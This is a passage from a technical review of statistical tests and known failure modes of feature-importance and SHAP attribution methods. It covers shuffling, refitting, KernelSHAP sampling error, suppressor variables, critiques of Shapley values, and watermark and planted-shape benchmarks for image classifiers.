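Correlated features make the two answers diverge further. Suppose the label equals $X_1$, $X_2$ is a copy of $X_1$, and the model returns the average of the two. For fair binary features, shuffling $X_1$ raises the squared error from 0 to 0.125. Removing $X_1$ and refitting leaves the error at 0, because the new model can use $X_2$ instead. Bénard and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited data, the shuffling score includes a term that grows with the dependence between features and doesn't measure the loss from removing one. *A Principled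 Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) reports no known fully valid test for the shuffling score, and notes that a plain t-test gives too many false positives when correlations are high.

Shuffling without refitting is useless for a global SHAP score in a linear model. The score is the average of $|\beta_j(x_j-\bar x_j)|$, which doesn't depend on row order, so every shuffle gives the same score as the unshuffled data.

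The four procedures compare as follows for 100 features:

| Procedure | Null hypothesis | Model fits | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the label | The label is independent of all features together | 1,000, using the largest score per shuffle | Rows are interchangeable |
| Shuffled copies (Boruta) | The feature is unrelated to the label and the other features | One per round, with 200 columns | Rounds act like independent trials |
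| Knockoffs | The feature is independent of the label given the others | 1, with 200 columns | The joint distribution of the features is known |
| Remove and refit | The best model predicts equally well without the feature | 101 | Both models are close to the best possible |

### When the true importance is exactly zero

An ordinary confidence interval is least reliable when the true importance is zero, as with the global SHAP scores discussed earlier. The reason is that many importance measures behave like squares. In a linear model with independent, standardised features, removing a feature with coefficient $\beta$ raises the lowest achievable squared error by $\beta^2$. The natural estimate is $\hat\beta^2$, where $\hat\beta$ has a standard error of $s$. Its error is

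$$\hat\beta^2-\beta^2=2\beta(\hat\beta-\beta)+(\hat\beta-\beta)^2$$

If $\beta$ is far from zero, the term $2\beta(\hat\beta-\beta)$ dominates, and it is normally distributed and shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. If $\beta$ is zero, that term vanishes and leaves a squared error, which is never negative and shrinks like $1/n$. The usual standard error, $2|\hat\beta|s$, shrinks along with the estimate, so the ratio of the estimate to its standard error never becomes normal.

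In this example, the failure makes the interval too conservative. The range $\hat\beta^2\pm1.96\times2|\hat\beta|s$ excludes zero only if $|\hat\beta|$ is more than 3.92 standard errors from zero. This would happen for a noise feature about once in 11,000 datasets. The interval would also miss a real effect three standard errors from zero, which an ordinary regression test would easily detect.

Refitting can produce the opposite error. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *Conditional Feature Importance revisited*, point out that the full and reduced models come from separate training runs, whose errors don't cancel. If the reduced model happens to be slightly worse, the difference will be clear on a large test set, and the noise feature will look important.

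*Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance* (2026) describes one of several remedies, a method by Williamson and colleagues that measures the two models' losses on separate halves of the data so that the variance of the difference no longer vanishes. This greatly reduces power. With 1,000 test rows and normal noise of variance 1, the difference in loss between the halves has a standard deviation of about 0.09. A feature must then explain roughly 15% of the label's variance to pass a one-sided 5% test, whereas a simple correlation test on the same rows could detect a feature that explains 0.3%. Reyero Lobo and colleagues also found low power in their simulations, where this was the only procedure whose false-positive rate exceeded 5%.

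Other methods avoid the normal approximation. *Estimation and Inference for Causal Explainability* (2025) switches to a randomisation test when the importance may be zero, and *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2025) develops a separate test of no importance for Shapley values. *Selective Inference for Shapley-Based Feature Selection in Nonlinear Regression Models* (2026) derives the exact null distribution for a Shapley-weighted reduction in loss. With normal noise, a noise feature's score is a weighted sum of squared normal variables, so it is always positive and the analyst can look up how large it should be by chance. The result holds only if the analyst chooses which feature to test without looking at the labels.

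### Measured false-positive rates and power

In each of 1,000 runs, Giesecke and colleagues trained a neural network on 10,000 rows with 12 informative features and seven noise features, then tested every feature on 5,000 new rows. Besides refitting, they used two tests that replace the feature's test values with values that are plausible given the other features. The holdout randomisation test draws new values, and the conditional permutation test rearranges the existing ones. Their own test, AICO, replaces the feature with a typical value, such as its mean, and checks whether the prediction gets worse for more than half of the rows.

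| Test | Noise features flagged at the 5% level (range over the seven) | At the 1% level |
|---|---|---|
| Refitting (LOCO) | 10.3% (9.0–12.5%) | 5.3% |
| Conditional permutation | 6.4% (4.2–7.7%) | 1.4% |
| Holdout randomisation | 5.1% (4.1–6.0%) | 1.1% |
| AICO | 1.7% (0.3–4.9%) | 0.4% |

Each feature's rate has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so the rates for holdout randomisation are consistent with its nominal level, while those for refitting are clearly too high. The separate training runs probably explain most of the excess. Both refitting rates are roughly what would be expected if random differences between the two networks made the test statistic about a third more variable.

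AICO's low rate means something different, because its null hypothesis is about the fitted network. A model that has fitted chance patterns in a noise feature usually predicts slightly better with that feature masked, so the test rarely flags it. The two noise features with the highest rates, 4.9% and 4.5%, were correlated with each other. Replacing one with its mean while keeping the other's value gives the network combinations that are rare in its training data. In a larger experiment with 2,000 runs, AICO flagged these two features about 6% of the time and the other noise features at most 0.1%. Averaging three networks and masking each feature with its expected value given the other features reduced the rate for every noise feature to 0.15% or less.

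All four tests found every informative feature in all 1,000 runs, so those runs can't be used to rank the tests by power. On a harder classification task, AICO's power depended on the number of test rows. Over ten runs, it found 76% of the informative features with 1,000 test rows and 35% with 100.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues compared more methods in *Semi-knockoffs*, on simulated data with only 300 rows and 50 correlated features. The refitting test with separate halves again exceeded its nominal false-positive rate, and the corrections that widen the confidence interval had very little power. Holdout randomisation also lost power because it sets rows aside for testing. Their own test avoids this split by generating two artificial versions of each feature, one predicted from the other features and one from the other features and the label. If the feature is independent of the label given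 the other features, the label doesn't help predict it, and the model's losses on the two versions have the same distribution. This test was among the most powerful in their simulations, although its guarantee is exact only if the two prediction rules are known.

Neither study measures a false-positive rate for SHAP. Giesecke and colleagues use SHAP only to rank the informative features and attach no p-values to it. Shuffling the label and refitting the model is still the most direct way for an analyst with SHAP scores to test whether the features are related to the label at all.

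## Ruling out calculation error and dependence between features

A score that stands out from its shuffled-label scores is unlikely to come from chance fitting, but an apparently unrelated feature can have a nonzero score for other reasons. The program may have calculated the score inexactly, it may have filled in the absent features in a way that credits one feature with another's effect, or the feature may help the model only in combination with another feature. It makes sense to check them in this order, because the calculation takes minutes to test and an error there would distort the other checks.

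### Testing the calculation on a model that ignores the feature

An analyst can test for calculation error with a model that is certain to ignore one feature. To build it, the analyst adds a column of random numbers to the data and wraps the fitted model in a function that deletes this column before making a prediction. The analyst then computes SHAP scores for the wrapped model with the same program and settings as in the real analysis. If the program fills in absent features with values chosen without regard to the known features, the extra column should score zero, apart from negligible rounding, and any larger score is a calculation error.

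Merrick and Taly prove that the exact score is zero. Their proof begins with a single reference row $r$, which supplies the values of the absent features. For each group of features $S$, the composite input $z(x,r,S)$ takes the features in $S$ from the row $x$ that the analyst wants to explain, and the rest from $r$. Feature $i$ then adds

$$f(z(x,r,S\cup\{i\}))-f(z(x,r,S))$$

The two inputs differ at most in feature $i$, so a model that does not use that feature returns the same output for both, and every term in the Shapley formula is zero. With many reference rows, the feature's score is the average of its scores for the single rows, so it is also zero. This holds whichever reference rows the analyst picks, and however few.

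Thirty features form about a billion groups, so programs usually work with a sample. Some add the features in randomly sampled orders. Each sampled difference is still zero for an unused feature, as long as the program uses the same reference rows on both sides of the subtraction. If it draws new rows for each side, it subtracts one noisy average from another, and the result won't be exactly zero.

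### The error from fitting to a sample of groups

KernelSHAP, a widely used version of SHAP, samples groups instead of orders. It looks for the scores whose sum over each group comes closest to that group's value, by minimising

$$\sum_{S} w(S)\Bigl(v(S)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Bigr)^2$$

where $w(S)$ is a weight that depends on the group's size, and the scores of all features must add up to $v(N)$. If the sum includes every group, the solution is the exact Shapley value. With only a sample of groups, it may not be.

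Suppose a model returns 1 when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1, returns 0 otherwise, and doesn't use a third feature, $x_3$. The row to explain is (1, 1, 1) and the reference row is (0, 0, 0). A group of features has the value 1 if it contains both $x_1$ and $x_2$, and 0 otherwise, so the exact scores are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The six groups other than the empty and full ones have equal weight. If the sample contains only the three single-feature groups, which all have the value 0, the best fit makes each score as close to 0 as possible while the three add up to 1. Each feature then gets a score of 1/3, including $x_3$.

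The interaction between $x_1$ and $x_2$ causes this error. If the output were a sum of separate effects, the fit would be exact for any sample of groups large enough to determine the scores, and $x_3$ would score zero. Drawing more groups reduces the error. With $K$ random draws from the six groups, the standard deviation of $x_3$'s score is about $0.41/\sqrt K$, or 0.04 for 100 draws and 0.02 for 400. Sampling each group together with its complement also reduces the error. In the example, {$x_1$}, {$x_2$} and their complements are enough to give scores of exactly 0.5, 0.5 and 0. This pairing removes the error from interactions between two features, but not all of the error from larger interactions. With ten features there are only 1,022 groups, so the program can use them all.

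Merrick and Taly knew of no proof that fitting to sampled groups is right on average, although their experiments showed no sign of bias. The extra column lets the analyst measure the sampling error directly. If its score is 0.01, a real feature's score of 0.01 can't be distinguished from this error until the program has used more groups. Quadrupling the number of groups should roughly halve the error, but it won't shrink a score that comes from chance fitting, because the chance pattern is in the model.

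### The error from too few reference rows

A small set of reference rows can't give an unused feature a nonzero score, but it does add error to the scores of features that the model uses. Each score is an average over reference rows, so Merrick and Taly give it a confidence interval of the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. In one example, a model predicted 210 bicycle rentals for a certain hour. With 100 reference rows, the hour of the day got a score of −10, with an interval from −36 to 15. With the full test set, the interval was 0.0 to 5.1. The standard KernelSHAP software displayed a warning if users supplied more than 100 reference rows, so the wide interval is more typical.

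The final average for the hour was only about 3 because large positive and negative effects cancelled. The feature added 140 to the prediction compared with a cluster of hours that had very few rentals, and subtracted 247 compared with a cluster of busy hours. It had the largest score of any feature for more than 60% of the reference rows. It is therefore worth checking the spread of the single-row scores before dismissing a feature with a small average.

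Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compared the SHAP software with exact Shapley values for 3,200 predictions on six datasets. The software ranked the features correctly for only 113 predictions, or 3.5%, although no dataset had more than ten features and all the features were binary. The errors may have been small, since a tiny error can swap two features with nearly equal scores, but the count doesn't show their size. Still, the result is a good reason not to read much into the order of several small scores.

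### How the program fills in absent features

If the calculation is sound, the next step is to check whether the program uses substituted values or conditional averaging. Conditional averaging fills in values from matching cases, so it can credit an unused feature that is correlated with a used one.

Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are fair binary features that agree in 80% of cases, and the model returns $x_1$. In a row where both are 1, the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5. Learning that $x_2=1$ raises the expected output to 0.8. So $x_2$ adds 0.3 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, and its score is the average, 0.15. The score for $x_1$ is 0.35. With substituted values, the scores would be 0 for $x_2$ and 0.5 for $x_1$.

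An analyst has to estimate the 80% from data, which adds some random error. This table shows the score of $x_2$ and its standard deviation:

| Rows | Conditional, $x_2$ independent of $x_1$ | Conditional, $x_2$ agrees with $x_1$ 80% of the time | Substituted values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 ± 0.025 | 0.15 ± 0.025 | exactly 0 |
| 10,000 | 0 ± 0.0025 | 0.15 ± 0.0025 | exactly 0 |

More data brings the score closer to 0.15, not zero. Shuffling the labels and refitting the model wouldn't reveal the cause either. The scores from shuffled labels would reflect only chance patterns, so the real score for $x_2$ would look highly significant by comparison.

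To test whether the program takes correlations into account, the analyst can add a second extra column, a noisy copy of an important feature, and again delete it before the model makes its prediction. If the copy gets a clearly nonzero score while the column of random numbers scores zero, the program does.

*Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes how TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for decision trees, averages over all the leaves that the known features don't rule out. For a tree with a single split at $x_1=10$, it treats the information that $x_1=8$ as if it were only that $x_1<10$. A feature that appears in none of the splits rules out no leaves, so it still scores zero, even though TreeSHAP is supposed to approximate conditional averaging.

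### Errors from limited data and from assumptions

Zhao and colleagues take conditional averaging as the standard and divide the error in estimating it into observation bias, which comes from having too few rows, and structural bias, which comes from wrong assumptions about how the features are distributed. Reducing one usually increases the other.

Their example of observation bias has two independent, normally distributed features and the model $10x_2$, which ignores $x_1$. The dataset has 100 rows, including one with $x_1=5$ and $x_2=1$, for which the model returns 10. The program estimates the expected output when $x_1=5$ by averaging over all rows with that value. Only this row has it, so the estimate is 10, although the true expected value is 0. The unused feature therefore adds 10 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its score is the average, 5, which is half of the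 prediction.

The row in this example is an outlier, but the same thing would happen with any row, because a continuous feature almost never takes exactly the same value twice. Adding rows wouldn't help, since the new rows would have new values. A binary $x_1$ would be much safer, with a typical error of 0.5 at 100 rows and 0.05 at 10,000. For continuous features, the usual remedy is to average over rows with similar values. This works for ordinary rows, but an outlier has few neighbours. Counting more distant rows as similar blurs real relationships, which is a structural bias.

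Substituting values for absent features avoids most of the observation bias because it treats those features as independent of the known ones. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the drawback with a price in two currencies, where $x_1=2x_2$. The formulas $10x_1+x_2$ and $x_1+19x_2$ therefore always give the same output. For the row (2, 1), whose output is 21, substituted values give scores of 20 and 1 with the first formula and 2 and 19 with the second. Conditional averaging gives each feature 10.5 in both cases.

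### Is credit for an unused feature a fault?

Merrick and Taly think conditional averaging can mislead. In their hiring example, someone using it to investigate discrimination would conclude that the model relies equally on sex and lifting ability, when its output depends only on sex.

Zhao and colleagues argue the opposite for analysts who want to learn about the world rather than about one particular formula. If two features carry the same information, which one the fitted formula uses is arbitrary. They also object that substituted values create impossible cases, such as a 20-year-old bank client with 25 years of work experience. The training data doesn't determine what the model should return for such cases, and an attacker can exploit this to manipulate the scores. To measure the problem, Zhao and colleagues combine values from different rows as the Shapley formula does and train a classifier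 to distinguish these hybrids from real rows. The share of hybrids that the classifier marks as unrealistic shows how far the method strays from the data.

The objection about impossible cases is serious for the scores of features that the model uses. It doesn't affect the zero for an unused feature, because Merrick and Taly's proof holds for any reference rows, realistic or not. The simplest solution is to compute both kinds of score. If a feature scores 0.15 with conditional averaging and zero on every row with substituted values, the model probably doesn't use it, and the feature is probably correlated with something the model does use. A scientist may find that correlation interesting, but it doesn't show how the model works.

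A feature's score also depends on which values are substituted for it. One of Merrick and Taly's models predicts whether a person has a high income, and they applied it to someone with no capital gains. Capital gains scored −0.03 when the substituted values came from the data and −0.79 when they were drawn uniformly from the whole possible range. Nearly every value in that range is above zero, so the second score compares this person almost entirely with people who have capital gains, even though more than 90% of the people in the data have none.

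In their loan example, a rejected applicant's income and debt-to-income ratio both scored 0.00 when compared with all applicants. When compared with accepted applicants only, the features scored 0.02 and 0.03, with a margin of error below 0.001. These scores are small but meaningful, because someone who has been turned down probably wants to know how they differ from those who were accepted.

### Suppressor variables

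If a nonzero score remains after these checks, the model uses the feature. The model may have fitted a chance pattern, or the feature alone may predict the label. The feature may also be a suppressor variable, which is unrelated to the label by itself but improves predictions by correcting another feature.

Let the signal $s$ and the noise $e$ be independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The label is $s$, and the features are $X_1=s+e$ and $X_2=e$. The feature $X_2$ is independent of the label, but $X_1-X_2$ equals the label.

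| Features available | Best prediction | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| $X_2$ | 0 | 1 |
| $X_1$ | $X_1/2$ | 0.5 |
| Both | $X_1-X_2$ | 0 |

In a row with $s=1$ and $e=2$, $X_1=3$, $X_2=2$ and the prediction is 1. With substituted values, $X_1$ scores 3 and $X_2$ scores −2. With conditional averaging, the expected output is 1.5 if only $X_1$ is known and 0 if only $X_2$ is known, so the scores are 1.25 and −0.25. Changing how the program fills in absent features therefore doesn't remove the score of $X_2$, and neither does collecting more data. With substituted values, the mean absolute score is 1.13 for $X_1$ and 0.80 for $X_2$.

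A negative score is easy to misread as a protective effect. In the glucose example from the first section, breakfast would get a negative score because it accounts for part of a high glucose reading, not because eating breakfast protects anyone from diabetes.

An analyst can detect a suppressor by refitting the model without it, but not by correlating each feature with the label. Here, removing $X_2$ raises the squared error on unseen rows from 0 to 0.5. The analyst can also check whether the feature is related to the others. $X_1$ and $X_2$ have a correlation of 0.71, so $X_2$ is not a noise feature.

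### Exclusive-or

Two uncorrelated features can also determine the label together even when each alone is independent of it. In the exclusive-or case, the label is 1 when exactly one of two fair binary features is 1. A model that has learned this rule returns 1 for such a row, and its average output is 0.5. Knowing either feature alone leaves the expected output at 0.5, and adding the other raises it to 1. Each feature adds 0 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so each scores an average of 0.25. In rows with the label 0, each scores −0.25.

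An exclusive-or feature produces a different pattern of signs from random labels. In the random-label table of Davila-Pena and colleagues, each feature's scores at its two values had opposite signs and nearly equal sizes. Their measure, which averages over rows with label 1, would give an exclusive-or feature 0.25 at both values. But averaging the signed scores over all rows with $x_1=1$, whatever their label, would cancel the positive and negative scores and make the feature look like noise.

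Checking every pair of features would find this case but not all similar ones. Suppose the label is 1 when an odd number of three fair binary features are 1. Each feature's score is then 1/6 or −1/6, but each pair of features is jointly independent of the label. Refitting the model without one feature reveals the dependence for any number of features, as long as the model can learn the rule. In both examples, removing one feature raises the best possible squared error from 0 to 0.25. Decision trees can have trouble learning these rules because they choose one split at a time, and a first split on any of these features improves the fit only by chance.

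These features aren't noise features either, because each one depends on the label and the other features taken together.

### Features that are irrelevant to one prediction

Huang and Marques-Silva argue that even exact Shapley values mislead, because they can be nonzero for features that are logically irrelevant to a prediction. In their definition, a set of features guarantees the prediction if holding those features at their current values keeps the output the same for all values of the other features. An explanation is a set that guarantees the prediction but would stop doing so if any feature were removed from it. A feature is irrelevant to the prediction if it belongs to no explanation.

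One of their examples has three binary features. The output equals $x_2$ if $x_1=1$, and $x_3$ if $x_1=0$. For the input (1, 0, 1), the output is 0. Fixing $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$ guarantees this, and no other minimal set does, so $x_3$ is irrelevant. But its Shapley value, with all inputs equally likely, isn't zero:

| Features already known | Expected output | After adding $x_3=1$ | $x_3$ adds | Weight |
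|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| $x_1$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/6 |
| $x_2$ | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

The weighted sum is 1/8. The calculation is exact and the features are independent, so the first two checks would not reveal a problem. The score for $x_3$ is positive because learning that $x_3=1$ makes an output of 1 more likely when $x_1$ is unknown.

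This kind of irrelevance is very different from independence of the label. If the labels follow the same rule, 75% of cases with $x_3=1$ have label 1, compared with 25% when $x_3=0$. The feature therefore predicts the label well in the population, but it plays no part in guaranteeing this prediction. Conversely, smoking in the drug trial is independent of the label but logically relevant to the output of 0.6 for a smoker over 65, because only smoking and age together guarantee that output.

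A relevant feature can also score zero. *Explainability is Not a Game* describes a model that predicts how many extracurricular activities a student takes up. It predicts one for every honours student, and for other students the number depends on their field of study and whether they come from a city. For an honours student in the sciences from an urban home, honours status alone guarantees the prediction, but its score is exactly zero, while urban background scores 0.08 and field of study scores −0.5. Honours status raises or lowers the expected number depending on the order in which features are added, and these effects cancel with the numbers in this example.

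Huang and Marques-Silva prove in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) that such cases exist for any number of binary features from three up. For each number, there is at least one function where an irrelevant feature gets a nonzero score. With four or more features, an irrelevant feature can have the largest score. The proof doesn't show that this is common. For four features, it guarantees that an irrelevant feature gets a nonzero score in about 250 of the 65,536 possible functions, although they describe this lower bound as loose.

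### The dispute over what Shapley values should measure

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) rejects the objection that Shapley values and logical explanations measure different things and so need not agree. It argues that if a feature of "paramount importance" for a prediction can score zero, the scores would mislead people however they were interpreted. It also points out that early advocates of Shapley values promised that any feature with no influence on the prediction would score zero.

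Whether that promise holds depends on what "influence" means. If it means changing the expected output for some group of known features, the promise holds because of the dummy property. If it means helping to guarantee this particular output, the promise is false, as the example with $x_3$ shows. Huang and Marques-Silva have therefore shown that Shapley values don't identify the features that settle a decision, but not that the values fail to summarize how the expected output changes as features become known. Their criticism still matters in practice, because someone affected by a decision is likely to ask what settled it.

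NeurIPS rejected *A Refutation* in 2023, but others have since taken up the argument. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), a paper about database queries, offers its own measures as a possible remedy. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) lists misleading scores "under certain model structures" among the known limitations of Shapley-based methods.

### The revised scores

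Huang and Marques-Silva no longer blame the Shapley formula. In *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (2025), Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva keep the formula but change the value of a group to 1 if the group guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. In the example with three features, only groups that contain both $x_1$ and $x_2$ have the value 1, so the scores are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. They prove that a feature's revised score is zero if and only if the feature is irrelevant. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) presents these scores as the correction to SHAP.

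When the output is a number, the analyst has to decide how small a change counts as no change, and in the paper's main example this choice affects the scores. The model returns 1 whenever $x_1=1$. When $x_1=0$, it returns −1/2 if $x_2=0$ and 3/2 if $x_2=1$. For the input (1, 1), the ordinary scores are 0 for $x_1$ and 1/4 for $x_2$. With any tolerance below 0.5, the revised scores are 1 and 0, as the authors intend. But the paper sets the tolerance at 0.5 and counts a difference of exactly 0.5 as no change. An output of 3/2 is then treated as equal to 1, so $x_2=1$ also guarantees the prediction and both features score 1/2.

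The revised scores can be much harder to compute. For one class of logical circuits, there are fast algorithms for ordinary SHAP scores, but Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing the revised scores is NP-hard. They also offer a partial correction that takes less computation. It runs the existing SHAP software on a function that returns 1 if the predicted class matches that of the original input and 0 otherwise. On six small decision trees, the ordinary software ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of 112 inputs, and the corrected version never did. But even with this correction, $x_3$ in the earlier example would still score −1/8.

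*The Explanation Game – Rekindled* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) estimates the revised scores by sampling orders of features. An irrelevant feature adds nothing in any order, so its estimate is exactly zero. But to save time, the paper checks the guarantee only on a sample of rows. If that sample is the original dataset and one column is a patient number, fixing the number leaves a single row, with no others whose predictions could differ. The number then counts as a complete explanation, even if the model ignores it. The same failure occurs in Zhao and colleagues' example with $x_1=5$.

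For random labels, the revised scores can be worse than the original scores. In the drug trial, with no tolerance, smoking and age would each score 0.5 for a smoker over 65, compared with 0.075 and 0.025 under the ordinary method. With four binary noise features and a classifier that returns only a class, the scores add up to 1 unless every combination of features gets the same class. Each feature therefore scores about 0.25 on average when the label is a fair coin toss, however many rows there are. Using probabilities with a tolerance of 0.1 would solve this for large samples. At 100,000 rows, chance differences between combinations would all be smaller than the tolerance, so every score would be exactly zero.

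## Tests on image classifiers and other neural networks

An analyst can check the scores of four binary features by hand, but a colour photograph of 128 by 128 pixels has 49,152 features, three for each pixel. In text, the features are tokens, which are words or parts of words. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so a pixel beside an informative one is usually informative too, and a background pixel can act as a suppressor variable. Nobody therefore knows which pixels in an ordinary photograph should score zero. The experimenter has to plant something in the image, such as a logo or a shape, decide whether it depends on the label, and score all of its pixels together.

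### How the methods score a pixel

Perturbation-based methods change the input and measure how the output changes. LIME alters many random groups of pixels and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. KernelSHAP does the same with Shapley weights.

Gradient-based methods use the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel, which a neural network can compute for all pixels in one backward pass. Integrated Gradients averages this derivative along a straight path from a reference image $\bar x$ to the actual image $x$, and multiplies it by the distance:

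$$a_j=(x_j-\bar x_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f(\bar x+t(x-\bar x))}{\partial x_j}\,dt$$

The scores add up to $f(x)-f(\bar x)$. For a linear model, each score is $\beta_j(x_j-\bar x_j)$. This is the formula from the section on sample size, with a reference value in place of the average. The reference is usually an image of zeros. Gradient SHAP approximates Shapley values using gradients at random points between the image and such references.

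Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides a network's output among the units of each earlier layer according to their contributions. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) points out that one version, LRP-ε, equals the gradient times the pixel value in some common networks. Another version, LRP-αβ, weights positive and negative contributions differently. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation compute a gradient but delete its negative parts on the way back through the network.

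### A watermark with and without information

In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues reported that LRP highlighted a photographer's watermark in images given to a classifier of horses and cars. The watermark was more common in one class, and the finding became a standard example of how attribution can expose a classifier's shortcuts. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether a watermark would stand out even if it carried no information about the label.

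They took 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs and made three versions of the dataset. In the first, a watermark consisting of a translucent white logo with text covered part of the image in 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs. In the second, the watermark appeared in 50% of each. The third had no watermarks. For each version, they split the data randomly five times and trained five convolutional networks per split. These networks detect local patterns anywhere in an image, and each had three convolutional layers and two fully connected layers.

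The networks in the first group learned the shortcut. Their AUC, the probability of rating a random dog photograph as more dog-like than a random cat photograph, was 0.92 on test data with the same link between watermark and class, but fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes. The networks in the second group had an AUC of about 0.89 on all three kinds of test data.

Clark and colleagues then scored every test photograph with and without the watermark, using five attribution methods at their default settings. Their measure is the relative importance of the watermark:

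$$\text{RIW}=\frac{\text{average absolute score of the watermark's pixels}}{\text{average absolute score of all pixels}}$$

The watermark occupies 1,983 of the 16,384 pixels, or 12%, so an RIW of 2 means that it receives 24% of the total importance. These are the averages for cat photographs with the watermark, by its role in training:

| Method | Tied to the class | Independent of the class | Absent |
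|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Edge filter, no classifier | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| Raw pixel values, no classifier | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

Without the watermark, the same area of the same photographs scored between 0.99 and 1.24 with the five attribution methods. The scores for watermarked dog photographs were slightly lower than those for cats but followed much the same pattern.

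In the middle column, a watermark with no information about the class gets an RIW of about 1.7 with four of the five methods. An analyst who compared the 1.89 for Integrated Gradients with 1 would conclude that the watermark is a shortcut, but about four fifths of the excess over 1 also appears when there is no shortcut. The correct baseline is 1.72, which an analyst can get only by training another network on data where the watermark is equally common in every class.

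### Is it prominence, information or novelty?

Clark and colleagues conclude that visual prominence drives the scores and that information has only a marginal effect. When they compare the first two kinds of training, the kind of training explains 2% to 3% of the variation in RIW, while the presence of a watermark in the test photograph explains 61% to 70%.

However, the figure for training understates the effect of information because it comes from a pool of marked and unmarked photographs, and the difference between those two groups accounts for most of the variation. The published means and standard errors imply that, among marked photographs of the same animal, the kind of training explains roughly 12% of the variation for Integrated Gradients and 20% for LRP-αβ. These effects are not negligible, but they are too small for an analyst to tell from one photograph whether the watermark was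 informative.

Every method gave the watermark its highest scores in networks trained without it, so the watermark's novelty affected the scores more than its information about the label did. These high scores may partly reflect how those networks behave, since their AUC fell from 0.90 on unmarked photographs to 0.87 when half of each class carried the watermark.

Suppression is harder to rule out than the paper suggests. A watermark that covers part of an animal hides information, and a good network may use the watermark's visible pixels to correct for the loss. Clark and colleagues expected this to produce a higher RIW after training with an independent watermark than after training without one, but found the opposite. However, the networks trained without a watermark were also reacting to a feature they had not seen in training, which could easily hide an effect of suppression.

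It also isn't clear how much the networks in the middle column used the watermark. Their steady AUC shows that it didn't consistently push them towards one class, but it could still have changed individual outputs. RIW can't settle this because it uses absolute values. A better test would run Integrated Gradients on the marked photograph with the unmarked version as the reference. Pixels outside the watermark would then score exactly zero, and the signed scores inside it would add up to the change in output that the watermark caused. Clark and colleagues already have the pairs of photographs for this.

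One experiment reversed the colour coding, so that 1 stood for black and 0 for white. The photographs look the same to a person, and retrained networks classified them equally well. But with Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, the watermark now lowered the RIW instead of raising it. The same happened with Integrated Gradients in the two groups of networks that had trained with watermarks.

The formula for Integrated Gradients shows why this can happen. A mid-grey pixel has the value 0.5 in either coding. Under a typical part of the watermark, it becomes 0.85 in the usual coding and 0.15 in the reversed one. With a reference of zero, the first factor in the formula therefore rises by 70% in the usual coding and falls by 70% in the reversed one. For these three methods, "prominence" partly means numerical distance from a reference that the analyst chooses. Deconvolution doesn't multiply by the pixel value,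 and the watermark raised its RIW in both codings, as it did for the edge filter. This reasoning doesn't account for LRP-αβ, which also kept its upward shift.

A second experiment changed the brightness of whole images in a set of 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles. Four of the five methods gave the lightness channel more importance in brighter images, whether or not brightness had been related to the class in training. The fifth, deconvolution, gave lightness extra importance in both darkened and brightened images, but only in networks for which brightness had been informative, which is what an analyst would want. So the claim that salience dominates doesn't hold for every method and manipulation. The experiments also used only small convolutional networks, and they controlled the watermark and the brightness but not the animals themselves, which may have scored even higher.

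### Planted shapes and four null models

In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) avoided that last problem by generating everything in the image that depends on the label. Each of their datasets has 40,000 greyscale images of 64 by 64 pixels, 2,000 of them for testing. The planted patterns are T-shaped or L-shaped tetrominoes, which are shapes made of four square blocks.

In the linear task, the first of four, a T near the top left is added to the background for one class, and an L near the bottom right is added for the other. The multiplicative task uses the same shapes and positions, but the shape rescales the background. In the third task, the position and rotation of the shapes vary between images. The fourth is an exclusive-or problem in which both shapes appear in every image, each with a positive or negative sign, and the label depends on whether the signs match.

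Each task has three backgrounds: independent noise, smoothed noise and real photographs. Smoothing correlates neighbouring pixels, so background pixels next to a shape become suppressor variables. Clark and colleagues adjusted the strength of the shapes until the classifiers reached at least 80% accuracy, then compared 16 attribution methods on logistic regression, a fully connected network and a convolutional network.

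One of their measures is the share of total importance that falls on the planted pixels. It resembles RIW but is not divided by area, so its chance value depends on the task. Two full-sized tetrominoes occupy 512 of the 4,096 pixels, or 12.5%, whereas one of the smaller moving shapes occupies 64, or 1.6%. Softening the edges makes both figures somewhat larger. A share of 12.5% is therefore no better than chance in the exclusive-or task but well above chance in the task with moving shapes.

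The benchmark includes, as baselines, four importance maps that do not use the classifier: uniform random numbers, the image itself, and the Sobel and Laplace edge filters. A method that beats the random map responds to something in the image, but perhaps only to its brightness or edges. If the method also beats the image and the edge filters, that is better evidence that its map reflects what the classifier learned.

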